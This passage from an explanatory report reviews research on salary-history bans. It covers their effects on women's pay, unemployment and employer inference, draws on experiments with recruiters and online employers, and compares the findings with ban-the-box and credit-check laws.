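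The largest losses appear in Tunc's study of displaced workers, people who lost a job because their workplace closed, work ran short or their employer abolished the post. The study uses a CPS supplement, conducted every two years, that records how long these workers were unemployed and what they earned before and after. In the data for 2012 to 2024, bans lengthened women's unemployment by 37.6 percent (7.8), or nearly seven weeks, with no clear effect on men's. Women's weekly pay in their current job was 14.5 percent lower (7.1) and men's was 9.5 percent higher (5.5), though the figure for men could be due to chance.

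Some of the fall in women's weekly pay may come from shorter hours. Tunc found that bans made displaced women 6.5 percentage points less likely to work full-time, and the pay estimates adjust for whether the old job was full-time but not for whether the new one is. Women whose previous pay was low for their qualifications lost about 17 percent (9), at least as much as women whose previous pay was high. This is more troubling for supporters of bans because, in theory, the low-paid women have the most to gain from hiding their previous pay.

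The results of the study by Sran and colleagues changed between versions. HR Dive described the 2020 version as showing that new hires' pay fell, and Tunc cites that version for a narrower pay gap. The March 2026 revision is the source of the finding, cited earlier in this report, that wages rose while hiring and job switching fell. In that revision, the pay gap does not narrow among new hires and widens among all workers, so the study no longer supports the claim of a narrower gap. Hiring and job switching fall more for women, and the quality of the match between workers and jobs declines for everyone.

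Sran and colleagues explain the wider overall gap partly by the larger drop in women's job switching. For example, if 10 percent of women and 10 percent of men change jobs in a normal year and each gets an 8 percent raise, job changes add 0.8 percent to the average pay of each sex. If job changers get 10 percent raises after a ban, but only 7 percent of women and 9 percent of men move, job changes add 0.7 percent to women's average pay and 0.9 percent to men's. The gap then grows by 0.2 percentage points a year, even though everyone who moves gets a bigger raise than before. A researcher who looked only at job changers would see the bigger raises but miss the wider overall gap.

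It is uncertain how much job switching fell. Sinha found no clear change. Bessen and colleagues estimate a drop of 0.2 percentage points (0.1) in the share of workers who had changed employer in the past three months, which they treat as negligible. But only about 5 percent of workers change employer in that time, so that drop would mean about 4 percent fewer moves.

Researchers also disagree about whether workers end up in less suitable jobs. *Silencing Salary Talk* (Serfling and Sun, 2026) finds that after bans, firms cut capital spending and research, while their productivity, profitability and market value rose relative to firms in other states. Most of these gains had faded by the fourth year, but the cuts in investment lasted at least five years. Serfling and Sun suggest that firms hired more carefully and dropped their weaker projects. Dropping weak projects would raise profitability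 even if hiring got no better, so the gains are only indirect evidence that workers were better matched to their jobs. On Glassdoor, employees also rated their firms higher for fair pay and career opportunities after the bans. Bessen and colleagues looked for signs of poor matches in staff turnover and output per worker, and found no significant overall change in either.

### Why the results conflict

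The table covers the five studies with results for both sexes.

| Study | Workers | Women's pay | Men's pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha | All workers aged 22 to 64, 2010–2019 | Up about 2% | No clear change | Narrower |
| Bessen and colleagues | Private-sector job changers, 2013 to early 2020 | Up 6.2% | Up about 2% | Narrower |
| Davis and colleagues | New public-sector hires, before the pandemic | Down | Down | No clear change |
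| Tunc | Displaced workers, 2012–2024 | Down 14.5% | Up 9.5%, possibly by chance | Wider |
| Sran and colleagues | New hires and the whole workforce | Up | Up | Unchanged for new hires, wider overall |

Much of the difference between Tunc's results and those for job changers could come from whether the workers still have a job. When someone moves straight from one job to another, an employer who knows her current pay knows what she would earn if she turned the offer down, so hiding that pay strengthens her bargaining position. A woman who has lost her job has no current pay to fall back on, and an employer who knows she is unemployed can guess that she will accept less than before. Her old salary is mainly evidence of what her work was worth, and a ban may take away that evidence without giving her much bargaining power.

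Because the studies that found gains measured different populations, their estimates can also be checked against one another. If about 5 percent of workers change employer every three months, roughly a fifth will have done so a year after a ban. A narrowing of 4 points among job changers would then narrow the gap in the whole workforce by about 0.8 points. Hansen and McNichols's estimate of 1 percent is close to that, but Sinha's estimate of 2 points is more than twice as large.

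Workers who did not change jobs may account for the extra narrowing. In Bessen and colleagues' data, women who stayed with their employer gained 1.6 percent (0.8) after bans, while men who stayed lost 0.7 percent (0.6). The gap between them narrowed by 2.3 points, mostly among people whose employers already knew their pay. Bessen and colleagues subtract this narrowing because it may reflect wider concern about women's pay in those states, but Sinha's estimate includes it. If women used news of better offers elsewhere to ask for a raise, the subtraction removes part of the ban's real effect. If they did not, much of Sinha's 2 points has some other cause.

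#### Pay-posting laws

Laws that make employers state the pay in job ads can raise wages without a pay-history ban. In *The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market*, Arnold, Quach and Taska (2025) estimate that these laws raised the share of ads with pay information by 30 percentage points and wages by 1.3 to 3.6 percent. That is nearly as much as Bessen and colleagues attribute to pay-history bans. In Colorado, both rules took effect in January 2021 as parts of the same act, so a before-and-after comparison there can't separate their effects.

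Timing limits how much posting laws can explain, because the data used by Sinha and by Bessen and colleagues end before Colorado's law, one of the earliest, took effect. Other provisions are harder to rule out, because some states, including Oregon and Massachusetts, passed their bans as part of wider equal-pay laws. Bans also led some employers to post pay voluntarily, raising the share of job ads with pay information by about 3 percentage points from a base of 9 percent, according to Bessen and colleagues. Some of the benefit of a ban may therefore come from applicants learning what the job pays.

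Posting laws raise wages, so they might hide losses from a ban but would not create them. Tunc's results fit this. Displaced workers took 29 percent longer (4) to find work in states that passed a ban on its own, and 15 percent longer (9) in states that passed it together with other employment rules. The difference could be due to chance. The grouping is also rough, because it depends on the act that created each ban. California counts as a state with a separate ban, though it now also requires pay scales in job ads.

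#### The pandemic and unemployment benefits

Tunc's data run to January 2024, and the effect on job-finding becomes clear only two to four years after a ban, which is 2020 to 2022 for the states whose bans began in 2018. If the pandemic made it harder for women to return to work in California or Massachusetts than in states without bans, that difference would appear in the estimates as an effect of the bans.

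Tunc tested for this by adjusting for the states that ended pandemic unemployment benefits early. The estimate for women and men together barely changed, from 19 to 18 percent. The adjustment doesn't account for other differences between the states, such as how long schools stayed closed, which could have affected women more than men.

Unemployment benefits may also help explain the longer searches, because people with better benefits can afford to search for longer. Serfling and Sun tested whether states' economies, politics, taxes and social policies predicted which states would adopt bans, and the only consistent predictor was the generosity of unemployment benefits. Tunc adjusts for the maximum number of weeks that a state pays regular benefits, but not for the amount. After bans, displaced workers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have received benefits, which could be a result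 of longer searches or one of the reasons for them.

Results from states whose bans bind only public employers are another reason for caution. Tunc estimates that displaced women's unemployment grew by 32 percent (15) in those states, compared with 39 percent (8) in states whose bans cover all employers. A ban covering only public jobs should have a much smaller effect than one covering all jobs, although the 32 percent estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with that. In a similar check on their own results, Bessen and colleagues found no significant change in private-sector women's pay after public-sector bans.

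When Tunc repeated the analysis with a different government survey, women's unemployment grew by 14 to 16 percent, less than half the original estimate of 37.6 percent. There was no clear effect on displaced workers as a whole. The bans therefore seem likely to have increased unemployment among displaced women, but probably by less than the original estimate.

#### Estimators and the small number of states

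States adopted bans in different years, and traditional difference-in-differences partly uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If the effect of a ban grows over time, this can distort the estimate or reverse its sign. Sinha assumes the effect is the same everywhere and at all times. Bessen and colleagues compare each group of new adopters only with places that had no ban yet, and say the traditional method gives nearly the same result. When Tunc switched to newer methods, women's estimated loss grew from 14.5 percent to between 24 and 28 percent, with standard errors of 13 to 14, and men's gain disappeared. The choice of estimator changes the size of these results but doesn't explain why some researchers find gains and others losses.

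A bigger weakness is that the evidence depends heavily on a few states. In the 2021 draft of *Perpetuating wage inequality*, the estimates for individual laws range from a fall of 9.2 percent in Maine to a rise of 13.8 percent in Alabama. Alabama has one of the weakest laws, so it is an unlikely place for the largest effect. Some of the state samples are small, and each law's estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed wages in that state at the time. The average across states is more reliable, and leaving out California hardly changes it.

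### What wage data can reveal about proxies

If employers could perfectly work out the past pay they are banned from asking about, new salaries would follow old ones as closely as they did before the bans. Sinha tested whether salaries still do, using the two CPS interviews a year apart.

Sinha first removed the part of each person's pay that sex, age, education, occupation and similar characteristics predict, then measured how much of the remainder in the first year carried over to the second. Among hourly workers who had changed jobs, the figure was 0.541 without a ban, so someone who had earned 10 percent more than predicted in the old job earned about 5.4 percent more than predicted in the new one. Bans lowered the figure by 0.092 (0.037), to about 0.45.

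This is the best population evidence against the claim that employers simply infer the missing salary from other information. It also counts against full unravelling, as do Sinha's data on job offers, in which the share of applicants who disclosed their pay fell by 22 points among men and 24 among women. Those data end in August 2019, so disclosure could have recovered later.

Bans modestly weakened the link between old and new pay, by somewhere between 3 and 31 percent, allowing for two standard errors either way. Skilled people tend to earn more in every job because employers can see their skill in interviews and references, so some of the link would remain even if no employer knew or guessed anything about past pay. The link that remains after a ban therefore does not measure how much employers guess.

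The test is least informative about women, whom most of these laws aim to help. The fall was 0.106 (0.053) for men and 0.072 (0.060) for women. Chance could explain the fall for women, which was close to zero in another version of the test. Employers may have kept guessing women's past pay better than men's, but the sample of women who changed jobs is too small to tell.

The test also can't show whether employers replaced past pay with a guess based on sex. If they had, they would have treated each woman more like the average woman, so the best-paid women should have lost and the worst-paid gained. Sinha divided workers into five groups by past pay, again after adjusting for their characteristics. Among men, the lowest group gained and the higher groups lost. Among women, the lowest group gained most, and the higher groups mostly gained a little too. Heavy reliance on sex would not produce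 this pattern unless something else was raising women's pay in the ban states at the same time. The raises among women who stayed in their jobs suggest that something else may have been.

The displaced women in Tunc's study don't fit the averaging pattern either, since those with low and high past pay both seem to have done worse. This could be because employers underrate women as a group and rely more on that belief when they can't see past pay. The pandemic could explain the results equally well if it made it harder for women of all kinds to find work.

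The evidence on race is no clearer. Sinha found that only white women gained, so the gap between white and Black women widened by about 3 points. One would expect a gap like this if employers were using race in place of past pay. But Bessen and colleagues found that non-white job changers gained more than white ones. Their non-white group includes everyone who did not identify as white, and they left out separate CPS estimates for Black workers because the sample was too small. However, they found gains of about the same size for newly hired Black workers in a different set of government data.

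Job ads show more directly what employers ask for in place of pay history. Bessen and colleagues examined tens of millions of online ads and found that employers asked for more education, experience and skills after bans. In the 2021 draft, the share of ads with an education requirement rose by 2.8 points (0.7) and the share with an experience requirement by 0.5 points (0.3). The increase barely changed after adjusting for whether the ad stated the pay, so it did not come only from employers writing more detailed ads. Pay-posting laws are also an unlikely cause, because the ads date from before 2019 and Arnold and colleagues found that those laws had no effect on education or skill requirements.

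Shoag found that employers also raised job requirements after bans on credit checks. Doing so need not be a way to guess past pay, since a degree may be the next best evidence that an applicant can do the job. Whether it hurts women depends on the requirement. Asking for more years of experience could exclude women who have taken career breaks, while asking for a degree could favour women in fields where they have more education than men. Bessen and colleagues did not test whether women's pay changed more in the occupations where requirements rose most.

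Ads also show only what employers request, not how much weight they give it, and no wage study measures that weight. The CPS records the sex, education and pay of people who got the job, but not their application files or any information about the applicants employers rejected. If one woman gets a low offer because the manager guessed from her sex, and another because he guessed from the name of her last employer, the two cases look the same in the wage data.

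## Experiments and surveys on what employers infer

Unlike wage data, experiments show what each employer could see about each applicant, and they let researchers hide past pay while leaving the rest of the file unchanged. One experiment involved real employers on a website, and another asked recruiters to judge fictional applicants. Neither let applicants choose whether to disclose their pay, so the evidence on how many people volunteer it comes from surveys.

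### Real employers who could not see past wages

In *How Do Employers Use Compensation History?*, Barach and Horton (2020) report an experiment on an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, data entry and design. Applicants for hourly jobs name the wage they want, called a bid. An employer who clicks on an application sees the person's earlier jobs on the site, normally with the hourly wage for each. For 14 days in late 2014, the site hid those wages from a random half of the employers who posted jobs. The results cover 5,922 employers.

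Employers who could not see past wages made more effort to learn about applicants. They asked questions of 13 percent more people and opened about 7 percent more applications, though that second increase could be due to chance. They also filled 43 percent of their openings, compared with 40 percent for employers who could see past wages.

Asking an applicant questions gives the employer information about that person. In the earlier example of an employer weighing several clues, a second interview cut the weight on the group average from a half to a third, and an informative answer should have a similar effect. But asking questions takes longer than looking at a past wage. When the site showed past wages again, the employers who had been unable to see them stopped asking the extra questions. Barach and Horton infer that employers did not think the savings from hiring cheaper workers were worth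 the extra screening.

Questioning an applicant on this site takes only a few minutes. Employers might gather less information and rely more on group averages where the next-best source is a half-day interview. Even on this site, only employers willing to hire beginners or people with moderate experience screened harder. Those who wanted experts did not, possibly because they already screened thoroughly.

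The experiment gives little evidence that employers try to recover hidden pay history. Employers who could no longer see it were no more likely than the others to mention wages, rates or earnings in their messages. Barach and Horton also found no sign that these employers gave more weight to ratings or experience, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. Employers could also have relied more on group membership. Applicants' names, pictures and countries stayed on the screen, and the main analysis does not compare the effects by sex or race.

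Hiding past wages also led employers to hire people who had earned less. Those hired had earned an average of $9.00 an hour in the past, 13 percent less than the $10.33 for people hired by employers who could see past wages. Barach and Horton explain this with the same logic as Phelps's model. An employer who knows less about each applicant judges them all to be closer to average, so cheaper applicants look like better value than expensive ones. This explanation doesn't require employers to have considered anyone's sex, because the average is that of all applicants.

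Among hires who negotiated over their bid, those whose past wages were hidden got 96 percent of it on average, compared with 88 percent for those whose past wages were visible. This fits the theory that employers use past pay to judge how little a worker will accept, but only 210 hires involved bargaining, so the difference could be due to chance.

Applicants did not know the site was hiding their past wages. If they had known, people with low past wages might have bid more and people with high past wages less, though Barach and Horton estimate bids would have changed very little. Well-paid applicants also had no reason to volunteer a figure they thought employers could already see. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ban would lose its effect as more people disclosed their pay.

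### What recruiters infer from a salary

In an ordinary audit study, researchers send invented applications to real employers and count the callbacks. Agan and colleagues ran a two-sided audit, in which they also invented the employer. They hired 256 professional recruiters, at their usual hourly rates, to screen applicants for a software engineering job. Each recruiter judged eight applications, four from men and four from women, for a total of 2,048.

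The researchers randomised whether the application form asked for current salary and how many of each recruiter's eight applicants disclosed it (none, four or all). They also randomised the applicants' current employers, some of which paid much more than others. Disclosed salaries were near either the 25th or the 75th percentile for engineers at the applicant's firm. The researchers set women's salaries 15 percent below those of men at the same firm and location, and included no explanation for the gap in the files.

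Recruiters decided whom to call back and what salary to offer. They also stated the most the firm should pay each applicant, which Agan and colleagues treat as a measure of perceived quality. They then estimated the salary each applicant would have a 50% chance of accepting, which measures the rival offers they expected the applicant to have. The table shows how much these figures rose with each extra dollar of disclosed pay, according to the paper's 2023 draft.

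| Source of the extra dollar | Expected rival offer | Most the firm should pay | Salary offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources together | $0.77 | $0.65 | $0.68 |
| Working for a better-paying firm | $0.77 | $0.64 | $0.68 |
| Earning more than others at the same firm, apart from the effect of sex | $0.79 | $0.70 | $0.73 |
| Being a man | $0.62 | $0.42 | $0.48 |

Recruiters took extra pay, whatever its source, as stronger evidence of rival offers than of the candidate's quality. They gave the least weight to extra pay that came from being a man. If a man discloses $100,000 and a woman in the same job at the same firm discloses $85,000, the $15,000 difference adds about $7,200 to the gap between their offers. It would have added almost $11,000 if recruiters had treated it like other pay differences within a firm.

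Recruiters may have thought that men's extra pay was a poor guide to ability, which would help women when pay is visible. Or they may have already assumed that men earned more, so that seeing the higher figure changed their opinion less. That assumption would hurt women when pay is hidden, because recruiters would guess a lower salary for a woman who doesn't disclose her pay than for a man who doesn't. Either way, recruiters were taking the applicant's sex into account when they interpreted the salary.

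The offers to silent applicants suggest that any such guess had only a small effect. When applicants disclosed their pay, the average offer was $109,100 for men and $98,900 for women, or 91 percent as much. When applicants stayed silent, the average was $98,000 for men and $95,100 for women, or 97 percent as much. The remaining gap could reflect the applicants' sex or other differences between the men's and women's files.

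That result depends on the pay gap the researchers built in, which corresponds to a large b in the earlier model. If the men and women had disclosed equal salaries, hiding those salaries could have hurt women.

The discount on men's extra pay is less well established than the other results. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Agan and colleagues report that an extra dollar had similar effects for men and women, and they do not mention the discount. The two findings are compatible, because in the draft, too, a higher salary raised men's and women's offers by about the same amount. The discount appeared only when the researchers isolated the part of pay that came from being a man.

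### What recruiters infer from silence

Applicants who stayed silent about their pay received offers about $7,300 lower than those who disclosed it. Recruiters treated silent applicants roughly as if they earned a salary at the 25th percentile for their firm. This fits partial unravelling better than full unravelling.

Silence about salary lowered men's offers by an average of $10,800 and women's by $3,900. In a summary of the study, Agan and colleagues suggest that recruiters interpret a woman's silence as discomfort rather than an attempt to hide a low salary. If so, this is statistical discrimination in women's favour, because recruiters judge each silent person by the usual reason for silence among people of their sex. A well-paid man who dislikes talking about money would get a lower offer because other men use silence to hide low pay.

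But part of the difference comes from the experiment's design. The women had lower salaries to disclose, so they had less to gain from disclosing even if recruiters interpreted everyone's silence the same way. When Agan and colleagues adjusted for the amount disclosed, the effect of disclosing no longer differed clearly between women and men. There is therefore stronger evidence that recruiters considered sex when interpreting salaries than when interpreting silence.

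Disclosure also made recruiters more certain about what an applicant would accept. For an applicant who did not disclose, they saw a gap of about $28,500 between an offer that would almost certainly fail and one that would almost certainly succeed. Disclosure narrowed this gap by about a third. The added certainty is valuable to recruiters because employers often reward them for hiring people cheaply. In 2022, a recruiter in Atlanta boasted online that she had hired someone for $45,000 less than the maximum her budget allowed. Many people criticised her, but other recruiters replied that they are usually rewarded for making low offers that candidates accept.

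### Why disclosure can raise offers but reduce callbacks

The recruiters' estimates fit the earlier model, in which higher past pay raises the offer but can make a callback less likely. According to the table, an extra $10,000 of past pay raised the offer by $6,800 but raised the most the firm should pay by only $6,500, so the firm's expected gain from hiring the applicant fell by $300. The extra past pay also raised expected rival offers by $7,700, so the applicant seemed less likely to accept, despite the higher offer.

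Among applicants who disclosed pay above $70,000, each extra $10,000 lowered the chance of a callback by 4 percentage points. Applicants who did not disclose their pay had an average callback rate of 64 percent. In the full sample, the effect was smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers tried several cut-offs, which makes the result less convincing, although $70,000 was the bottom of the pay range they gave the recruiters.

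Disclosing pay also seems to have affected men's and women's callbacks differently. Recruiters called back 61 percent of men who disclosed their pay and 66 percent of men who did not. For women, the rates were 64 percent with disclosure and 62 percent without. Agan and colleagues call some of their estimates of how not disclosing affects callbacks imprecise. If the pattern is real, a ban would lower the salaries men are offered but improve their chances of getting an offer.

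Hiding past pay seems to have had the opposite effect in Barach and Horton's marketplace, where it shifted hiring towards people who had earned less. This is probably because applicants there had already submitted wage bids, so employers knew roughly what each would cost and used past wages mainly to judge quality. The recruiters had no bids, so they also used past pay to estimate what an applicant would cost. A ban may therefore make it harder for well-paid applicants to get hired where employers ask for expected pay, and easier for them to get callbacks where employers don't.

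Agan and colleagues combined their results with survey data on who discloses pay to simulate a ban. In the simulation, women's average offer went from 91 to 97 percent of men's, mainly because men's offers fell by about $8,300. Women's offers didn't clearly change, and neither did the difference between men's and women's callback rates. A ban that ended after the first offer narrowed the pay gap less. Davis and colleagues also found lower pay among new public employees, but Sinha found no such fall. The simulation assumes that employers and applicants don't adapt in other ways, such as searching harder, which employers did in Barach and Horton's experiment.

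The results could differ in other occupations. Software engineers with sought-after skills often have several offers, so recruiters had good reason to associate high pay with strong competition. Where firms disagree more about who the best workers are, a highly paid applicant could be the better bargain. The recruiters also worked only from written applications. In an interview, a well-paid applicant could have explained that she would accept less.

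Another weakness is that 14 percent of the recruiters did not finish the task. They were more likely to drop out if the form did not ask about pay or if none of their applicants disclosed it, possibly because judging applicants without knowing their salaries took more effort. If so, the results for applicants who did not disclose their pay come disproportionately from recruiters willing to make that effort, and those who quit might have relied more on stereotypes.

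### How many applicants volunteer their pay

Recruiters reacted to a disclosed salary in much the same way whether or not the form had asked for it. This suggests that bans work mainly by changing how many applicants disclose their pay. To find out how many would disclose it, Agan and colleagues surveyed about 500 American workers in November 2019 and about 500 more in May 2021.

Across both surveys, 28 percent of workers said they would disclose their pay whether or not an employer asked, 52 percent would do so only if asked, and 19 percent would never do so. A ban on asking therefore affects what employers learn from only about half of applicants, even if employers obey it. A quarter of respondents said an employer had asked for their current pay during their latest job search, and the survey's tables imply that this share was about the same in places with and without bans. Some of those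 searches may have happened before the bans began.

Thirty-four percent of men would always disclose their pay, compared with 22 percent of women. The gap is still about 11 points after adjusting for salary, industry, occupation and education, so men's higher salaries don't fully explain it. Discomfort may explain some of the gap, since 54 percent of women and 48 percent of men said they were fundamentally uncomfortable answering an employer's question about past pay.

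People are also more willing to disclose their pay when they expect others to do so. If their pay compared well with that of other applicants, 29 percent of respondents would disclose it even if nobody else did, and 86 percent would if nine in ten others did. If it compared badly, the figures were 10 and 64 percent. More than a third would keep an unfavourable salary to themselves even if everyone else disclosed, which is also consistent with partial unravelling.

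A ban can slow this process by changing what applicants expect of one another. In the 2021 survey, respondents thought 54 percent of applicants would answer a question about their pay but only 30 percent would volunteer it. Respondents also needed to believe that more of the other applicants were disclosing before they would volunteer their own pay than before they would answer a question about it.

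In the 18 months between the two surveys, the share of respondents who would always disclose their pay rose by 6 to 8 percentage points from 25 percent. The share who would disclose only if asked fell by 11 points from 58 percent, so employers' questions came to matter less. These changes would make bans less effective, but Agan and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused them. The pandemic began between the surveys, and only about 20 respondents lived in Maryland or Colorado, the only states that introduced bans in that period.

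Workers seem to worry more about looking underpaid than about looking expensive. Almost half said they would be less likely to disclose their salary if it was below the normal range for a job, while 30 percent said the same of a salary above the range. Yet 58 percent expected employers to use past pay in deciding whether to make an offer. Of those whom employers had asked about past pay, 80 percent said the question came before any offer. A ban that applies only until the first offer would therefore stop most of these questions, though employers could ask later instead.

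Employers may also learn something about an applicant's personality when the applicant volunteers a salary. People who would volunteer their pay scored higher on extraversion and lower on neuroticism, even after the researchers adjusted for characteristics that usually appear on an application.

The survey respondents came from a website that recruits people for online studies, and most of the questions were hypothetical. Men and women were about equally likely to say they would answer a question about past pay. But among the 252 people who had been asked in a real job search, women were about 9 percentage points less likely than men to have disclosed their pay. That difference shrinks and becomes unclear after adjustment for other characteristics, but it suggests hypothetical answers may understate women's reluctance.

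The salaries people disclose may also be false. If an employer asked, 56 percent of respondents would give their true salary and 22 percent would give a higher one. If the law prevented employers from asking, 26 percent would volunteer a figure, but nearly half of those would lie, usually by exaggerating. Only 3 percent thought that employers always check volunteered figures. Employers who don't check learn less from disclosure than the theory of unravelling assumes, and if they believe the figures, they will reward applicants who exaggerate.

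### Asking what applicants expect to earn

Even strict bans let employers ask about expected pay, and the answer may reveal much of the pay history that the bans hide. If the analyst asks for 10 percent more than her old salary, she asks for $59,400, the same amount the employer's old formula would have given her.

Employers already commonly ask applicants about their desired pay. In the surveys by Agan and colleagues, 39 percent of respondents, and 55 percent of those earning more than $68,000, said that an employer had asked about it in their latest job search. Overall, 25 percent said that an employer had asked about their current pay. Employers who asked about current pay were about twice as likely as others to ask about desired pay, so they seem to use the two questions together more than as alternatives. The surveys don't show whether employers ask about desired pay more often after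 a ban.

Barach and Horton's experiment partly tests how well expected pay can replace past pay, because all employers on the site could see applicants' bids. If bids had contained all the information that past wages did, hiding the wages would have made no difference. But employers who couldn't see past wages asked more questions and hired different people. Still, bids seem to follow past wages closely. The people these employers hired had earned 13 percent less than other hires and had bid 11 percent less. An employer who sees a low bid can therefore guess that the applicant's past pay was low too, and may not need to guess if the bid is already a bargain.

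Expected pay may also be a proxy for sex. *The Central Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) cites growing evidence that women expect lower salaries than comparable men, especially among the highest earners. An employer who bases offers on expected pay could pay women less without knowing their past pay or considering their sex. Hiding applicants' past pay or names would not prevent this.

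The question can still help some applicants. Someone with a high salary can use it to show that she would accept less, which may stop an employer from rejecting her as too expensive. An underpaid applicant can ask for what the work is worth if she knows that figure, for instance from a pay range in the job ad.

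## What happened when other information was banned

Wage data can't show how much weight employers give to an applicant's sex once they can no longer see her past pay. Researchers have looked for this kind of shift more directly after three other bans, which covered questions about criminal records, credit checks on job applicants, and the use of sex in pricing car insurance. The first two resemble pay-history bans because they hide a fact about the individual while employers can still see race and sex. The insurance ban removed sex itself, so the worry was instead that insurers might use a permitted item, such as occupation, as a proxy for it.

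### Criminal records

Many American job application forms used to have a box for applicants to tick if they had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask about convictions at the start of hiring but let them check later. In New Jersey, employers may check after the first interview, and in New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters expected these laws to help Black men in particular, because Black men are more likely to have a record. But an employer who wants to avoid people with records still has a reason to guess which applicants have one, because an interview is wasted if a later check rules the applicant out.

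#### Callbacks before and after the laws

Amanda Agan, who also worked on the recruiter experiment, tested this with Sonja Starr. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), they report sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, summarises the design in *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. The jobs were entry-level, mostly at retail and restaurant chains. Each store received a pair of applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The researchers randomised whether each man had a felony conviction, whether he had finished high school or held a GED (an equivalency certificate), and whether he had spent a year out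 of work.

Employers who asked about records called back 8.2 percent of applicants with a conviction and 13.4 percent of those without. While they could ask, they called back 10.7 percent of Black applicants and 11.5 percent of white applicants, a difference that could be due to chance. After the laws banned the question, they called back 10.4 percent of Black applicants and 14.8 percent of white applicants, so white applicants' advantage grew from 7 to 43 percent.

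Agan and Starr wrote in a brief for the Cato Institute that the gap did not grow, and may have shrunk, at employers that had never asked about records. A general change in attitudes is therefore an unlikely explanation for this result.

The averages conceal larger changes for some applicants. Suppose that half of the applicants of each race had a conviction, and that a conviction lowered the callback rate by 5.2 percentage points for both races. The published averages then imply roughly these callback rates:

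| Applicant | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no conviction | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Black, conviction | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| White, no conviction | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| White, conviction | 8.9% | 14.8% |

J-PAL reports that the actual results follow the same pattern. White men with a conviction gained a lot, Black men with a conviction gained much less, and Black men without a conviction lost.

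On these figures, employers treated Black applicants after the laws as if about 56 percent of them had a conviction, and white applicants as if none did. The true difference is far smaller. In data that Agan and Starr used for comparison, 18.5 percent of Black men and 15.7 percent of white men had a conviction by age 22. In the earlier model's terms, employers' mistaken belief about the group (d) was large. Before the laws, Black applicants with clean records were protected from that belief because employers could see their records.

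Employers also chose a poor proxy in race. Having a GED instead of a high school diploma predicts a criminal record much better than race does, and employers may lawfully consider it. Yet callback rates did not depend on whether applicants had a GED or had spent a year out of work. A firm that weighted each clue by its reliability, as in Phelps's model, would have considered the GED and given race much less weight.

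The experiment measured only callbacks, and only one to five months after the laws took effect. *Research Supports Fair Chance Policies* (2024), a fact sheet from the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, cites a working paper suggesting that employers discriminate in this way only until they adjust to the new rules. Agan and Starr's data can't confirm or refute that.

#### Did fewer Black men find work?

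Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, applied difference-in-differences to CPS data for 2004 to 2014 to test whether ban-the-box laws affected employment. They studied men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree because this group includes many people who have recently left prison. After the laws took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men in this group and 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the evidence for Hispanic men was weaker.

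Other results fit the idea that employers were avoiding groups they expected to include many former prisoners. The losses were largest among men who had not finished high school. They were smaller where the group made up more of the local population, perhaps because employers there couldn't turn away the whole group and still fill their vacancies. They were larger when national unemployment was high and employers had more applicants to choose from. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have left prison recently, became more likely to have a job. Hostility to Black applicants alone would not explain why employers favoured the older men.

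But Doleac and Hansen had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected the errors and repeated the analysis with two government surveys. In the CPS, the estimated loss hardly changed. In the much larger American Community Survey (ACS), they detected no effect on employment. The two results differ by more than chance would explain. Burton and Wasser found no sign that the difference comes from whom the surveys sample or how they weight the answers, and only limited evidence that it comes from how often they interview people.

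Doleac and Hansen preferred the CPS, partly because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008. They also found a loss in ACS data from 2008 onwards, which made the CPS result more convincing, but the results from the two surveys no longer match once the laws are recorded correctly. The ACS result is also stronger evidence than a null result usually is, because a survey that large should detect a loss as big as the one in the CPS.

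Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found another reason for doubt in the CPS itself when they extended the data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. Among young Black men without degrees, the laws were associated with a fall in employment of 3 to 4 percentage points up to 2014 and a rise of 2 points after that, with no clear effect over the whole period. Lower unemployment in the later years could explain the change. But the early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang doubt that such narrow laws could have had so large an effect. Tunc's estimates for pay-history bans have a similar problem, since women's job searches seemed to lengthen almost as much where the ban covered only public employers.

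The evidence that ban-the-box laws put many young Black men out of work is therefore weak. The callback evidence is stronger, because Agan and Starr controlled everything that employers saw. Both sets of results could be right. Hardly any of the laws in Doleac and Hansen's data covered private employers, while the experiment involved private chains, almost all of which dropped the question when the law required it. Compliance is not always that high. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey that found 21 percent of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016. Men who lost callbacks at firms that had dropped the box may also have found work at firms that had never used one.

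It is also unclear how much ban-the-box laws help people with criminal records, the main group they are meant for. Terry-Ann Craigie's national study found that people with records were more likely to get public-sector jobs after the laws took effect, with no sign of racial stereotyping, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. But two other studies, of Massachusetts and Seattle, found no increase in employment for people with records.

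#### The advocates' objection

Advocates for people with records dispute the conclusions economists draw from this research. NELP's *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* argues that "statistical discrimination" is a misleadingly neutral name for racial profiling. In NELP's view, an employer who assumes that a young Black man has a record breaks civil rights law, is usually wrong about him, and has no need to guess, because the law lets employers check records later in hiring. NELP therefore wants governments to keep the bans and enforce discrimination law. A writer for OnLabor compares repealing the bans to paying a ransom to hostage-takers, because it would give in to employers who exclude Black applicants without records when they can't openly exclude people with records.

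NELP's *Racial Profiling in Hiring* adds that the underlying problem is racism in hiring, which the bans did not create. The group often cites an experiment by the sociologist Devah Pager in which employers called back 17 percent of white applicants with a criminal record and 14 percent of Black applicants without one.

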